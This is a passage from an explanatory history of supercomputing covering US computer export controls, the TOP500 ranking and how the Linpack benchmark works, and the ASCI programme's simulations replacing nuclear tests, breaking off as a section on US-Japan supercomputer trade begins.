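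Some programs also ran badly on clusters, especially those that could not be split into parallel parts or that had to respond quickly on a battlefield. Industry experts estimated the market for the traditional machines that suited such programs at about 300 a year, few enough to track. Simulating nuclear explosions also required secret codes and test data that no exporter could supply. Computers were therefore more useful to Russia and China, which had tested weapons and had such data, than to countries new to nuclear weapons.

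Licences could also show the government who was buying. A limit could do this without stopping any sales, since each application gave officials a name to check. They could check it against the Entity List, the government's list of foreign organisations of concern, which was later used against Chinese supercomputer centres. But officials had to know which names were suspicious, and the 1998 study found that they knew too little about individual buyers. The Silicon Graphics sale was one such failure, since a published handbook would have identified the customer.

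The cost to American industry was disputed. In 1994 the Council on Competitiveness, which favoured trade, put the losses from remaining controls at $640 million in sales and 12,240 jobs. Ten years later the affected sales to China, at least, looked modest. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that licence applications for computer equipment, technology and software for China came to $35 million in the 2004 fiscal year, while total American computer exports to the country were $780 million. The figure for applications may understate the loss, because companies do not apply for licences they expect the government to refuse.

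Lewis's *H200*, a critical history of American export controls, concedes that they can make an opponent's programmes more expensive and less capable, but argues that the gain was too small to justify the damage to American companies. Lewis also blames the limits on computer exports for encouraging China to invest in its own chip industry. India's experience partly supports this argument, because controls did prompt the state to pay for a domestic product. But that product took few sales from Cray abroad, and Indian institutions went back to American machines when they could. The result could well be different for a larger country that invested for longer.

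### Adjusted peak performance

By 2000 officials and manufacturers agreed that MTOPS needed replacing. One proposal was to count processors, but nobody could agree on how to define a processor. Another was to require licences for any computer fast enough to enter the TOP500, so that the limit would rise automatically as the computers on the list got faster.

In December 2005 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement instead adopted a simpler calculation called adjusted peak performance, and the United States added it to its regulations in April 2006. It counts only additions and multiplications on floating-point numbers of 64 bits or more. It multiplies the peak rate of each vector processor, in teraflop/s, by 0.9 and that of any other processor by 0.3, then adds the results to give a total in weighted teraflops.

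The first American limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops. A machine built from ordinary microprocessors reached it at a peak of 2.5 teraflop/s, and a vector machine at 0.83. The weights put stricter limits on the specialised computers that were still scarce and hard to imitate. IBM's fastest computer had reached 92 teraflop/s in early 2005, so the new limit still covered machines far slower than the leaders. Critics objected that it merely replaced one measure of speed with another. The limit also gave officials no new way to find out whether a buyer had joined several permitted machines together.

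## The TOP500 ranking and the Linpack test

The TOP500, which one proposal would have used to set export limits, began as statistics for a small conference in Germany. Hans Meuer, a computer scientist at the University of Mannheim, recalls in *The TOP500 Project of the Universities Mannheim and Tennessee* that he published yearly counts of the world's vector computers starting in 1986. By the early 1990s vector machines had serious competition from parallel ones, and no accepted definition of a supercomputer covered both. Jack Dongarra, an American specialist in numerical software, told TOP500 that Meuer tried processor counts before deciding to rank individual machines.

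Meuer and a new assistant, Erich Strohmaier, decided not to use a fixed definition. According to Berkeley Lab, they knew of several hundred vector supercomputers but doubted that there were a thousand, so they chose to list 500. They persuaded Dongarra to contribute his Linpack test and presented the first list in Mannheim in June 1993. A CM-5 at Los Alamos came first with 59.7 gigaflop/s. Its maker, Thinking Machines, had built five of the top ten, according to TOP500's *No 1. system in June 1993*.

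The organisers had planned to compile the list only once. They compiled another that November for an American conference, and TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) explains that comparing the two editions persuaded them to continue. Horst Simon of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory later joined them. No government runs the list, although Dongarra, Strohmaier and Simon all held posts at DOE laboratories, and the DOE owns several of the leading machines. Owners or manufacturers enter machines voluntarily, run the test themselves and submit the results through a website.

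### How Linpack works

Linpack was originally a library of programs for solving equations. Its 1979 manual included Dongarra's table of how long various computers took to solve a system of 100 equations. The TOP500 ranks computers by their results on High-Performance Linpack (HPL), a version that lets the computer's owner choose the number of equations, *n*.

Mathematicians write such a system as *Ax* = *b*. *A* is a table of *n* by *n* coefficients, *b* is a list of known numbers and *x* is the list of unknowns. In Linpack the coefficients are random and the table is dense, meaning that hardly any of them are zero. The program solves the system by elimination, a method that also works on paper. Take two equations:

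2*x* + *y* = 5
4*x* + 5*y* = 13

Subtracting twice the first equation from the second removes *x* and leaves 3*y* = 3, so *y* is 1. Substituting this into the first equation gives *x* = 2. With *n* equations, the program uses the first to remove one unknown from all the others, then uses the next to remove another, until the last equation contains a single unknown. It then works backwards to find the rest. The program reorders the equations as it goes to avoid dividing by very small numbers, which would magnify rounding errors. Finally, it checks the answer's accuracy.

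Removing the first unknown changes about *n*² coefficients. Each change takes a multiplication and a subtraction, or 2*n*² operations in all. The next unknown takes about 2(*n* − 1)², the one after that 2(*n* − 2)², and so on. These add up to roughly (2/3)*n*³, and the remaining work is much smaller. The standard count is

operations = (2/3)*n*³ + 2*n*²

The machine's speed is this number divided by the running time. For *n* = 10 million, the first term is about 6.7 × 10^20 and the second is 2 × 10^14. A computer sustaining 1 exaflop/s would take 667 seconds, or about 11 minutes. The table of coefficients would fill 800 terabytes of memory. Doubling *n* would require four times the memory and eight times the work, so the same computer would need 3.2 petabytes and an hour and a half.

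As with other parallel programs, larger problems usually give higher speeds, so owners tend to choose one that nearly fills the memory. The best speed they achieve is called Rmax and determines the machine's rank. The list also gives Rpeak, the theoretical peak speed. LineShine ranks first and El Capitan second, even though El Capitan has a slightly higher Rpeak, because LineShine reaches 80% of its peak on Linpack and El Capitan only 64%.

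### Why other tests give different results

Few scientific programs run anywhere near as fast as Linpack. In the example with 10 million equations, the computer performs about 6.7 million operations for every number in the table. HPL takes advantage of this by dividing the table into blocks small enough to fit in a processor's caches. Multiplying two blocks of 1,000 by 1,000 takes 2 billion operations but involves only 2 million numbers. The processor can do a thousand operations for each number it fetches, so it spends little time waiting for memory.

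In a simulation on a mesh, the processor does much less with each number. Nearly all the coefficients in the equations are zero, and the program doesn't store those. The High-Performance Conjugate Gradients test (HPCG) uses equations of this kind and is largely a test of memory and networks. LineShine sustains only 0.8% of its peak on it. HPCG starts with a guess for *x*, calculates *Ax*, uses the difference from *b* to choose a better guess, and repeats. Calculating *Ax* uses each stored coefficient in just one multiplication and one addition. For those two operations the processor typically fetches an 8-byte coefficient and a 4-byte index giving its position, or 6 bytes per operation. At that rate, an exaflop/s would require memory that delivers 6 exabytes per second. The processors must also repeatedly combine their results into a single total, and none can continue until that total is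 ready.

The other supplementary test, HPL-MxP, measures how much a computer gains from less precise arithmetic. It solves a dense system of equations by elimination, as Linpack does, but can use lower-precision numbers for most of the work, which makes the first answer only roughly right. The program then calculates the remaining error in double precision, uses the results of the elimination to find a correction, and repeats this until the answer is as accurate as Linpack's. With 10 million equations, a correction takes about 4 × 10^14 operations, less than a millionth of the work of the elimination, so a few corrections add very little time.

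The table compares the two fastest machines, using speeds from TOP500's *Highlights* (2026). The November results are the same.

| Measure | LineShine | El Capitan |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical peak (Rpeak) | 2.736 exaflop/s | 2.821 exaflop/s |
| Linpack (Rmax) | 2.198 exaflop/s | 1.809 exaflop/s |
| HPCG | 0.0220 exaflop/s | 0.0174 exaflop/s |
| HPL-MxP | 7.92 exaflop/s | 16.7 exaflop/s |
| HPCG speed as a share of Linpack speed | 1.00% | 0.96% |

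LineShine, which ranks first, is 22% faster than El Capitan on Linpack and 26% faster on HPCG. El Capitan, which has GPUs, is more than twice as fast as LineShine on HPL-MxP. Which machine is faster therefore depends on the work, and a government that mainly wanted to train AI models would have little reason to prefer LineShine.

Lower down, the rankings differ more between tests. Japan's Fugaku, which dates from 2020, is ninth on Linpack, with a quarter of El Capitan's speed, but third on HPCG, where it is only 8% slower than El Capitan. America's Aurora is fourth on Linpack but sixth on HPCG, just behind a computer owned by the oil and gas group Eni that is little more than half as fast on Linpack. CHIE-4, an AI machine owned by the Japanese company SoftBank, is 21st on Linpack and seventh on HPL-MxP, where it reaches 24 times its Linpack speed.

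### The ranking in politics

Meuer thought that competition between countries, manufacturers and computing centres helped explain the list's success, according to Oil IT Journal's *TOP500 founder looks back at high performance computing (HPC)*. A single number for each machine was also easy for politicians to use.

In Japan, the TOP500 ranking became part of a budget dispute. The government was paying for the K computer, which its developers intended to be the world's fastest. At a public spending review in November 2009, the politician Renho asked why Japan had to be first and what was wrong with being second. The review panel recommended almost freezing the project's budget, but the government restored most of the money after Nobel laureates and other scientists protested. The K computer took first place in June 2011. Renho's question was reasonable, since a slightly slower machine would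 have been nearly as useful to scientists, but it became notorious in Japan as an example of hostility to research.

American politicians also paid attention to the ranking. In November 2010 a Chinese machine, Tianhe-1A, took first place. Two months later President Obama mentioned in the State of the Union address that China had become home to the world's fastest computer, in a passage about foreign competitors' investment in research. His science advisers had given the ranking less weight in December 2010. They thought the United States should not fall far behind on tests of practical importance, but that a single-minded pursuit of the highest flop/s was probably not in the national interest.

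Governments and state media still publicise good results. *China’s LineShine retains top world supercomputer ranking, leads two global benchmarks* (Ma, 2026) credits the machine's success to domestically developed technology. A South Korean state research institute announced that its new computer, Hangang, had come 12th in November 2026 (이데일리, *국가 슈퍼컴 6호기 '한강' 세계 순위 12위 기록*, 2026). These announcements show that the rank has publicity value, but the Japanese dispute is better evidence that it can affect spending, although the scientists who defended the K computer also cared about research unrelated to the list.

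### The case against Linpack, and the organisers' reply

The limits of Linpack were already known in 1993. *The TOP25 Supercomputer*, a report drawing on that November's list, discusses them but still uses the TOP500 as the most comprehensive source and counts its real test results for every machine as a strength. The National Research Council warned in 2005 that Rmax was a poor guide to performance on programs limited by memory or communication. Linpack overstates the speed of real programs by different amounts on different machines, which matters more than the overstatement itself. Fugaku's HPCG speed is 3.6% of its Linpack speed, while Aurora's is 0.6%.

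Critics also worried about the effect on purchases. A buyer with a fixed budget can spend it on more arithmetic units or on faster memory, a better network and more storage, but Linpack rewards the arithmetic units. The Next Platform's *The Calm Before The Exascale Storm* describes a related problem with racing towards round-number speeds. These milestones attract investment, but cautious customers postpone purchases until they can tell the "stunt machines" from designs with a commercial future.

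The best-known protest came from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois. In 2012 its managers declined to enter Blue Waters in the list, although the new NSF-funded machine would probably have ranked near the top. The NSF had asked for high sustained speed on real scientific programs, and the centre had bought large amounts of memory and storage for them. William Kramer, one of the project's leaders, argued that the list measured how much an owner had spent rather than what the machine was worth, and that it encouraged centres to make poor choices. The centre was still boycotting the list in November 2025, according to The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around*.

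The TOP500 organisers acknowledge that people have criticised their choice of test from the start. They reply that any supercomputer can qualify, whatever its design, if it can solve equations with floating-point arithmetic. They also argue that any other single test would be just as specialised and harder to run on every machine. Linpack works on computers of almost any size, which makes results from different decades comparable. The organisers add that ranking machines by peak speed would be worse, because some new computers have been too unreliable to finish a Linpack run. Dongarra also helped to design the HPCG and HPL-MxP tests, and the organisers publish the results of both beside the main list.

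This is a good defence of Linpack as a source of statistics. *The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing* (Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues, 2015) emphasises the list's value for identifying trends in technology, and a test can reveal those even if it exaggerates every machine's speed. The defence is weaker when a government treats the rank as a goal, because it then has a reason to buy the machine that does best on the test. Publishing extra results helps only if owners submit them and politicians read them. JUPITER Booster, the German machine in fifth place, had no HPCG result in June 2026.

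### The November 2026 list and what it leaves out

The November 2026 list, the 68th, has the same top ten as the June edition. Only 27 of the 500 systems are new, down from 45 a year earlier. TOP500 calls 27 the lowest number ever "by a wide margin". The highest-ranked new system is Hangang, at 342.6 petaflop/s.

*全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026) reports that the combined Linpack speed of all 500 systems rose by 4.4% in six months to 19.57 exaflop/s, and that the speed needed to enter the list rose by 7.3% to 2.857 petaflop/s. The total depends heavily on a few machines, with the five above an exaflop/s accounting for 38% of it. The total had grown by 25% in the six months to June, and LineShine alone supplied well over half of that increase.

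The organisers see the low turnover as a sign that growth has moved to "AI factories", large clusters for training and running AI models. Открытые системы's *Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500* (2026) reports that they also see a move from capability systems, which work on one enormous problem, to capacity systems, which handle many jobs for many users. The shift to AI is plausible, since AI companies are buying huge numbers of the chips that supercomputers also use, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because turnover had been falling for years. TOP500 (2020) reported that the November 2020 edition also set a record for the fewest new entries, two years before ChatGPT appeared. The Next Platform dates the slowdown to 2008 and links it to the end of a long period in which smaller transistors used proportionately less power. Owners then had less to gain from a new machine and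 could keep the old one longer.

ServeTheHome's *November 2023 Top500 New Systems Analysis* (2023) observed that owners have also become less interested in taking part. A fall in new entries can therefore reflect fewer submissions, fewer purchases or both, and readers cannot tell which from the list alone.

Some of the machines missing from the list belong to governments. Intelligence agencies rarely publish details of their computers, and China stopped submitting its leading systems for several years. According to insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025), China was known by November 2025 to have several unlisted machines of roughly exascale speed. LineShine joined the list in 2026, but no other large Chinese system appeared with it. The national totals also count machines regardless of speed, so LineShine and a machine one 770th as fast each add one.

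Private AI clusters are probably the larger omission. Their owners have little reason to enter, because a Linpack run occupies a cluster that could be earning money, reveals its size to competitors, and measures double-precision arithmetic, which AI hardly uses. 翁's article cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the world's installed AI computing power equals that of more than 15 million Nvidia H100s, a GPU introduced in 2022. Most of it belongs to a few American companies.

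Microsoft's Eagle, in seventh place, is one of the few large commercial GPU clusters on the list. It has 14,400 H100s and sustains 561 petaflop/s on Linpack, or about 39 teraflop/s per GPU. At that rate, 15 million H100s would sustain about 585 exaflop/s, 30 times the total for the whole list. The real figure would be lower, perhaps much lower, because Epoch's estimate converts many kinds of chip into H100s by their usefulness for AI, and some of those chips do double-precision arithmetic slowly or not at all. The chips are also spread across many sites, so they could not work together on one set of equations. Even if the 585 exaflop/s figure were ten times too high, the AI chips would have more Linpack capacity than all 500 listed systems combined.

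## The Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative: simulation in place of nuclear tests

In November 1999, computers at Sandia, Livermore and Los Alamos took the first three places on the TOP500. The DOE had bought all three under the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative (ASCI), a programme to simulate nuclear weapons in enough detail to make testing them unnecessary. The programme spent more than $5.2 billion in its first ten years. Much of what is known about it comes from *Delivering Insight* (Larzelere, 2009). Larzelere had run ASCI's headquarters office and wrote the history for Livermore, so its figures are more useful than its favourable judgements of the programme.

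### Ageing weapons and no tests

The United States last tested a nuclear weapon in September 1992. President Bush suspended tests that October, and President Clinton extended the moratorium and in 1995 backed a treaty banning all nuclear explosions. The Senate never ratified the treaty, but the moratorium continued.

Every year the directors of the three weapons laboratories still had to tell the president whether the weapons were safe and would work. This was becoming harder. Because Bush had also halted new designs, old weapons had to stay in service longer than their designers intended, and nobody fully understood how decades of radioactivity would affect their parts. Factories had changed their methods, so some replacement parts could not be identical to the originals. The weapons were also small and light for their power, which left little room for error.

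Designers could not settle such questions with the existing codes. Randy Christensen, a Livermore scientist, later explained that when a simulation's results differed from a test's, designers adjusted numerical "knobs" until the two matched. Most codes also worked in one or two dimensions, which is reasonable for a new weapon that is symmetrical about an axis. Cracks and corrosion are not symmetrical, so simulating them properly requires three dimensions.

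Victor Reis, who took charge of the DOE's weapons programmes in 1993, proposed a policy called stockpile stewardship. The laboratories would inspect ageing weapons more closely, build new facilities for experiments that stopped short of a nuclear explosion, and develop much better simulations. ASCI was responsible for the simulations. Reis also had an institutional motive. He recalled in 2005 that the first task had been to save the laboratories and that the test ban provided the reason.

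Planners gave themselves ten years because the last scientists who had worked on real tests would start to retire around 2005. These scientists were the best people to judge whether a new code reproduced the tests.

### How planners arrived at 100 teraflop/s

In 1994 Christensen and a colleague, Charlie McMillan, estimated how fast a computer the programme needed. They started with a two-dimensional simulation of a weapon's primary, the smaller nuclear explosive that ignites the more powerful thermonuclear stage, or secondary. It took 500 hours on a Cray Y-MP. They expected a third dimension to multiply the work by 1,000 and better physics to multiply it by about 100, for a total of 50 million hours. A designer needed the answer within about 100 hours, or four days, to be able to remember the question. That would take 500,000 Crays, each with a peak of 333 megaflop/s:

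500,000 × 333 megaflop/s ≈ 167 teraflop/s

Planners assumed that more efficient programs would reduce this requirement somewhat and set a goal of 100 teraflop/s. Livermore's fastest computer at the time reached 13.7 gigaflop/s, so the goal required a 7,300-fold increase in ten years. Processors that doubled in speed every 18 months would provide a factor of about 100, and the laboratories would have to get the rest by using many more processors.

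Los Alamos and Sandia later confirmed the estimate, but it was rough. The factor for better physics was a round number, and a different guess could have changed the answer severalfold. Because the calculation used peak speeds, it also assumed that programs would reach as large a share of peak on the new machine as on a Cray, which had unusually fast memory.

The computation a simulation requires rises steeply with its detail. Halving the width of the cells in three dimensions produces eight times as many cells. The time steps usually have to be halved as well, because a shock wave should not cross more than about one cell per step, so the work grows 16-fold. A computer 7,300 times as fast can therefore run a simulation with cells only about nine times narrower in the same time, since 9.2 to the fourth power is roughly 7,300.

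Designers wanted the extra detail because a coarse mesh introduces errors. When a simulation gave an odd result, they could not tell whether the mesh was too coarse or the code was missing some physics. Christensen and McMillan expected a 100-teraflop/s machine to reduce mesh errors enough that designers could rule them out as the cause.

### Buying machines that did not exist

ASCI planned to reach its goal through a series of purchases. *An ASCI Terascale Simulation Environment Implementation* (Seager, 1999) lists machines of 1, 3, 10, 30, at least 50 and finally 100 teraflop/s, the last due in 2004. Each purchase took 18 to 24 months from the first preparations to the first delivery, and the laboratories usually ordered computers that had not been designed yet.

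Gil Weigand, ASCI's first director, announced its first purchase in January 1995, before the programme had a budget. The machine would contain thousands of ordinary Intel processors and go to Sandia, which dismayed the computing directors of Los Alamos and Livermore. Weigand's office found $15 million in a fund for sharing technology with industry, and Sandia gave bidders 30 days to respond. The contract required Intel to keep supplying hardware until the machine met its specification. In December 1996 the computer, ASCI Red, became the first to exceed a teraflop/s on Linpack. Intel stopped selling supercomputers within about a year because doing so put it in competition with the companies that bought its chips.

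Los Alamos and Livermore preferred a different design, in which small groups of processors each shared a memory and a network connected the groups. They thought manufacturers could also sell such computers to businesses. (The names Red and Blue come from the colours of the marker pens that people used to sketch the two designs at a meeting in March 1995.) ASCI had money for one Blue machine but ordered two, Blue Pacific from IBM for Livermore and Blue Mountain from Silicon Graphics for Los Alamos. It did so in case one company failed, and because computer networks were not yet secure enough for designers at one laboratory to run secret codes on another's machine.

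ASCI wrote its contracts to avoid the difficulties the laboratories had had with LARC, Stretch and the STAR-100. The Blue contracts had few fixed requirements and many targets, so a manufacturer could compromise on one target to meet another. Bidders for a later machine, Purple, had to provide at least half a byte of memory for every flop/s and meet minimum speeds for the memory and network. These requirements kept them from meeting the performance target with arithmetic units alone. Purple's contract also let both sides renegotiate at regular reviews and leave without heavy penalties if they could not agree.

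Manufacturers delivered a small machine first so that programmers could start work before the full one arrived. IBM installed the first part of Blue Pacific in September 1996, with a peak of 136 gigaflop/s. In early 1998 it replaced the processors, raising the peak to 918 gigaflop/s, and began delivering the full machine that October.

Through its PathForward programme, ASCI also paid companies to develop parts that they might not have produced in time on their own. It supported Lustre, a system for storing files across many disks, and networks for connecting processors. The Advanced Simulation & Computing Program's *25 Years of Accomplishments* calls Lustre the most commonly used file system in major computer centres. Several PathForward products also worked in clusters of mass-produced computers. Larzelere guesses that the laboratories paid tens of millions of dollars for each cluster,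 compared with low hundreds of millions for the largest ASCI machines.

### Money for people and software

ASCI spent roughly $780 million on computers in its first decade, only about 15% of its total spending. More than 80% paid for people to develop the technology. Clinton requested $45 million for 1996, and Congress approved $85 million even though it was cutting other programmes. By 2001 the annual budget was $747 million.

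Much of the work went into replacing old codes, because most attempts to move them to parallel machines gave poor results. The laboratories had long avoided such rewrites, but in many cases they now had to start from scratch, without new nuclear tests to check the results. One person had often written most of an older code, whereas ASCI used teams of 20 to 30 people, who worked on a code for years and ran automatic checks every night to catch new mistakes.

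The programme also funded five university centres to simulate unclassified problems that involved similar physics. The University of Chicago studied nuclear flashes on neutron stars, for example, and the University of Utah studied explosions in fires. This gave the laboratories access to outside expertise without revealing weapons designs.

The original plan lacked programmes for displaying enormous sets of results, using computers remotely, and checking the codes, and ASCI had to add them in 1997. The omission of code checking is surprising, since the need to check codes before experienced staff retired was the main reason for the ten-year deadline.

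### The machines

The table compares the 1999 plan with what the laboratories received. Speeds are in teraflop/s. Red's speeds are for 1999, after an upgrade raised its peak from 1.8.

| Machine | Maker | Laboratory | Planned speed and date | Installed | Peak | Linpack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Intel | Sandia | 1, late 1996 | 1997 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Blue Mountain | Silicon Graphics | Los Alamos | 3 | 1998 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
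| Blue Pacific | IBM | Livermore | 3 | 1999 | 3.8 | 2.1 |
| White | IBM | Livermore | 10, early 2000 | 2000 | 12.2 | 7.3 |
| Q | Compaq, later part of Hewlett-Packard | Los Alamos | 30, spring 2001 | 2002 | 20.5 | 13.9 |
| Purple | IBM | Livermore | 50 or more, spring 2002 | 2005 | 92.8 | 75.8 |
| BlueGene/L | IBM | Livermore | Not in the plan | 2005 | 367.0 | 280.6 |

Blue Pacific passed its first demonstration at IBM's plant in September 1998, three months earlier than the contract required, but making it reliable took longer. According to Seager, a change in how the processors were made had introduced a fault that appeared only after Livermore's programs had run on the whole machine for 8 to 16 hours. The laboratory spent nearly a month tracking down this fault and several software problems. Silicon Graphics had first proposed building Blue Mountain with 4,096 processors sharing one memory,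 but it delivered a simpler design of 48 separate computers with 128 processors each.

White was about half a year late and somewhat faster than planned. It was the world's fastest computer until Japan's Earth Simulator overtook it in 2002. Q missed its targets by the most, arriving about 18 months late with two-thirds of the intended speed. Purple was meant to meet the 100-teraflop/s goal for 2004, but IBM delivered it in 2005 with a peak of 92.8 teraflop/s. Both official histories nevertheless call it a 100-teraflop/s machine. The shortfall is small given that Purple was nearly 6,800 times as fast as Livermore's fastest computer of 1994.

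Computing also became much cheaper. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2002), White cost about $9 million per teraflop/s, which implies a price of around $110 million. Livermore bought Purple and BlueGene/L together in 2002 for $290 million, or about $0.6 million per teraflop/s.

ASCI was less successful at maintaining a choice of suppliers. Nine companies presented papers at its first workshop in 1994, and within a year four of them had gone bankrupt or left the supercomputer business. IBM built four of the seven machines in the table, including the last two. The programme seems to have helped IBM far more than it helped smaller firms, although Cray later built a successor to Red for Sandia and based a successful range of computers on it.

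### BlueGene/L

BlueGene/L reached nearly four times ASCI's goal with a very different design. The floor area of the earlier machines grew almost as fast as their speed, from 148 square metres for Red to 1,266 for Q. In 2000 two Livermore managers visited an IBM research centre to look at networks and learned about a computer that IBM was designing for particle physics at Columbia University. It used a huge number of small, slow, low-power processors. In November 2001 Livermore signed a contract for IBM to develop a version for weapons research, a year before it agreed to buy a full-sized machine.

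Under this co-design contract, Livermore and IBM staff worked together daily for three years. Each chip contained two processors, some memory and the network circuits, which saved space and power and left fewer separate parts to fail. The finished machine had 131,072 processors, each with a peak of 2.8 gigaflop/s, while Purple had 12,288 processors, each nearly three times as fast.

BlueGene/L was fast, but it could not replace Purple. It had about 0.09 bytes of memory for every flop/s, compared with Purple's 0.53. Its processors exchanged data most quickly with their neighbours, which suits simulations of metals, since atoms mostly affect others close by. In a nuclear weapon, radiation carries energy across the whole device, so simulating one also requires distant processors to exchange data. When the project began, David Nowak, one of the managers who had visited IBM, said that the design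 could address only some of the laboratories' problems.

### What the simulations delivered

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory ran the first three-dimensional simulation of an exploding primary on Blue Pacific in late 1999. It took 492 hours, or more than 20 days, on 1,000 processors and produced 6 terabytes of data. By the laboratory's account, a simulation of a secondary followed on White in spring 2001, and Livermore and Los Alamos linked the two stages late that year. The chronology in Larzelere's history dates the secondary simulation to April 2000 and the linking to September 2002, but the history's list of milestones puts the secondary simulation in fiscal year 2001, which fits Livermore's date.

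The primary simulation was much less ambitious than the one planners had said they needed. A thousand of Blue Pacific's processors had a combined peak of about 0.66 teraflop/s, so they could have performed at most 1.2 × 10^18 operations in 492 hours. Planners had estimated in 1994 that they needed 167 teraflop/s for 100 hours, or 6 × 10^19 operations, about 50 times as many. The code must therefore have used coarser cells, simpler physics or both, unless it was far more efficient than expected. A Livermore manager later described the early milestones as proofs of principle, which seems accurate.

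Other simulations replaced measurements that were difficult to make. Some explosives that are hard to set off by accident produce hydrogen fluoride, which is so corrosive that few experimental data existed. Livermore scientists used 3,840 of Blue Pacific's processors to simulate a mixture of hydrogen fluoride and water, following 600 atoms and 1,920 electrons. In 2005 another team used BlueGene/L to simulate the metal tantalum as it solidified. Earlier simulations had been too small to show more than part of a single crystal grain. The team simulated some 500 million atoms, enough to watch whole grains form and meet. The program sustained over 100 teraflop/s, more than a quarter of the machine's peak, for seven hours.

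### The case against relying on simulation

The main objection to stockpile stewardship was that nobody could fully check a simulation of a nuclear explosion without conducting a nuclear test. A faster computer solves the equations more accurately but does not show whether they are the right ones. Paul Robinson, Sandia's director, told Congress in 1996 that scientists still did not understand some aspects of nuclear explosives at the level of physical principles. Floyd Spence, who chaired the House National Security Committee, asked how a computer could simulate those aspects. Bruce Tarter, the director of Livermore, was also very sceptical at first.

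ASCI distinguished two kinds of checking for its simulations. Verification means checking whether a program solves its equations correctly, for example by giving it a problem with a known exact answer. Validation means checking whether the equations describe the real world, by comparing the program's results with experiments. The laboratories had records of more than 1,000 nuclear tests and could run new experiments on materials and on parts of weapons. They could also use powerful lasers to reproduce some of the conditions inside an explosion.

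These comparisons can reveal errors in a code, but they cannot prove that it will be accurate in every case. The old tests mostly involved new weapons, while the laboratories now need to assess old ones with replacement parts. The laser experiments do not reproduce a complete weapon. A code that matches all the available data could still be wrong about a combination of conditions that nobody has measured. Confidence in the simulations should therefore be highest for small changes to well-tested designs and lower for anything new.

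The laboratories partly addressed this with a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties. A margin is the gap between a weapon's expected performance and the point at which it would fail. To estimate the uncertainty, scientists rerun the simulation many times with slight changes to the design and see how much the result varies. If the margin is much larger than the uncertainty, they can certify the weapon without predicting its performance exactly. However, repeated runs of one code reveal only the uncertainties that its developers knew to include, so if the code is missing some physics, every run will have the same error.

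The method also needed a different mix of computers. JASON, a group of mostly university scientists who advise the government, reported in 2003 that its main concern was a shortage of capacity for ordinary jobs. ASCI had concentrated on machines that could run one enormous simulation, but designers now needed to run large simulations many times.

Some critics objected to the way ASCI managed its software. Its milestones rewarded new abilities, such as simulating a secondary in three dimensions. Meeting one showed that a code could complete a calculation, but not that the answer was right. Douglass Post and Richard Kendall, who studied code projects at Los Alamos and Livermore, warned that a project would fail if its schedule was set without regard to its requirements. Some of the projects they studied did fail. ASCI based its deadlines on annual budgets and the expected retirement of staff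 who had worked on nuclear tests, so this criticism applied to the programme's basic plan. But the codes depended on the judgement of those staff, and under a looser schedule they might have retired before the work was done.

The strongest practical evidence for stewardship is that the laboratories have assessed the weapons every year without asking the country to resume testing. The directors found the evidence good enough to sign the assessments, but this does not independently confirm that the simulations are correct, because nobody has exploded an old weapon to check them. The directors had a reason to want the programme to succeed, since it paid for much of their laboratories' work, but a director who doubted a weapon would have taken a serious risk by staying silent.

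### The programme after 2005

ASCI is now the Advanced Simulation and Computing programme of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the DOE agency that has run the weapons programmes since 2000. It still funds codes, computers and university research at the same three laboratories. Its later machines include Roadrunner, which in 2008 became the first computer to sustain a petaflop/s.

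The programme's work has moved from assessing old weapons towards changing them. In its 2022 report, the Advanced Simulation & Computing Program counted five weapon modifications and life extensions under way, the most in the agency's history. One of them, the B61-12, combines several versions of a 50-year-old bomb and should keep it in service for at least another 20 years. Engineers used simulations to fit the bomb to the F-35 fighter before they had an aircraft to work with, and flight tests later confirmed the results. This agreement is good evidence for the mechanical codes, which engineers can still test in full, but little evidence for the nuclear ones.

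According to the same report, simulation is a cornerstone of the annual assessments, and the programme is expected to help develop new weapons as well. Developing new weapons would be a harder test of the codes than maintaining existing ones, whose predecessors were tested in Nevada. Three-dimensional simulations were by then regularly replacing two-dimensional ones, but running many of them at high resolution was not yet routine. The programme expected it to become routine with El Capitan, which would arrive more than 20 years after the first three-dimensional simulation of a primary.

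## The United States and Japan: trade disputes and the Earth Simulator

In 2002 Japan's Earth Simulator replaced ASCI White as the world's fastest computer, with about five times its speed on Linpack. This surprised many people in Washington, although Japan's government had been helping its computer industry since the 1970s. The two countries had also argued over trade in supercomputers for much of the 1980s and 1990s.

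### Japan's programmes and its vector machines

By the mid-1980s Japanese companies were among the world's best makers of semiconductors. The National Research Council credits subsidised research that began in the 1970s and trade policies that kept foreign competitors out of the Japanese market. Officials had supported chipmaking mainly to build a computer industry that could compete abroad, since the same electronics companies made both chips and computers.

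Two Japanese programmes aimed directly at advanced computers. Japan's trade ministry started Superspeed in 1981 with a budget of about ¥23 billion. Its target was 10 gigaflop/s, more than 60 times the peak speed of a Cray-1, and much of the money went to research on faster circuits. The Fifth Generation project began in 1982 and cost more than ¥50 billion over about a decade. Its researchers tried to build artificial intelligence machines that would draw conclusions from stored facts and logical rules. The council judges that the Fifth Generation project posed little threat to American companies in the end, but fear of it helped DARPA win support for Strategic Computing.

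Fujitsu, Hitachi and NEC, which already made large business computers, began selling vector supercomputers between 1983 and 1985. Superspeed ran until the end of the decade, so it can't have contributed much to these first models. They were fast because each processor had several sets of arithmetic units. NEC's SX-2 of 1985 ran at 167 million cycles per second and had four adders and four multipliers, which worked on different parts of the same list of numbers. Its peak was 8 × 167 million operations per second, or 1.3 gigaflop/s. One processor of a Cray X-MP could reach about 200 megaflop/s.

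A user could get this speed without dividing a program among processors, but the program needed to work on long lists of numbers. Four adders can do 64 additions in 16 cycles instead of 64, but the start-up time stays the same, so it takes up a larger share of the total. The Japanese companies also supplied good compilers that turned ordinary programs into vector instructions. They soon dominated their home market and sold some machines in Europe. In the United States they sold a few, to oil companies for example, but hardly any to the government.

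### Closed markets on both sides

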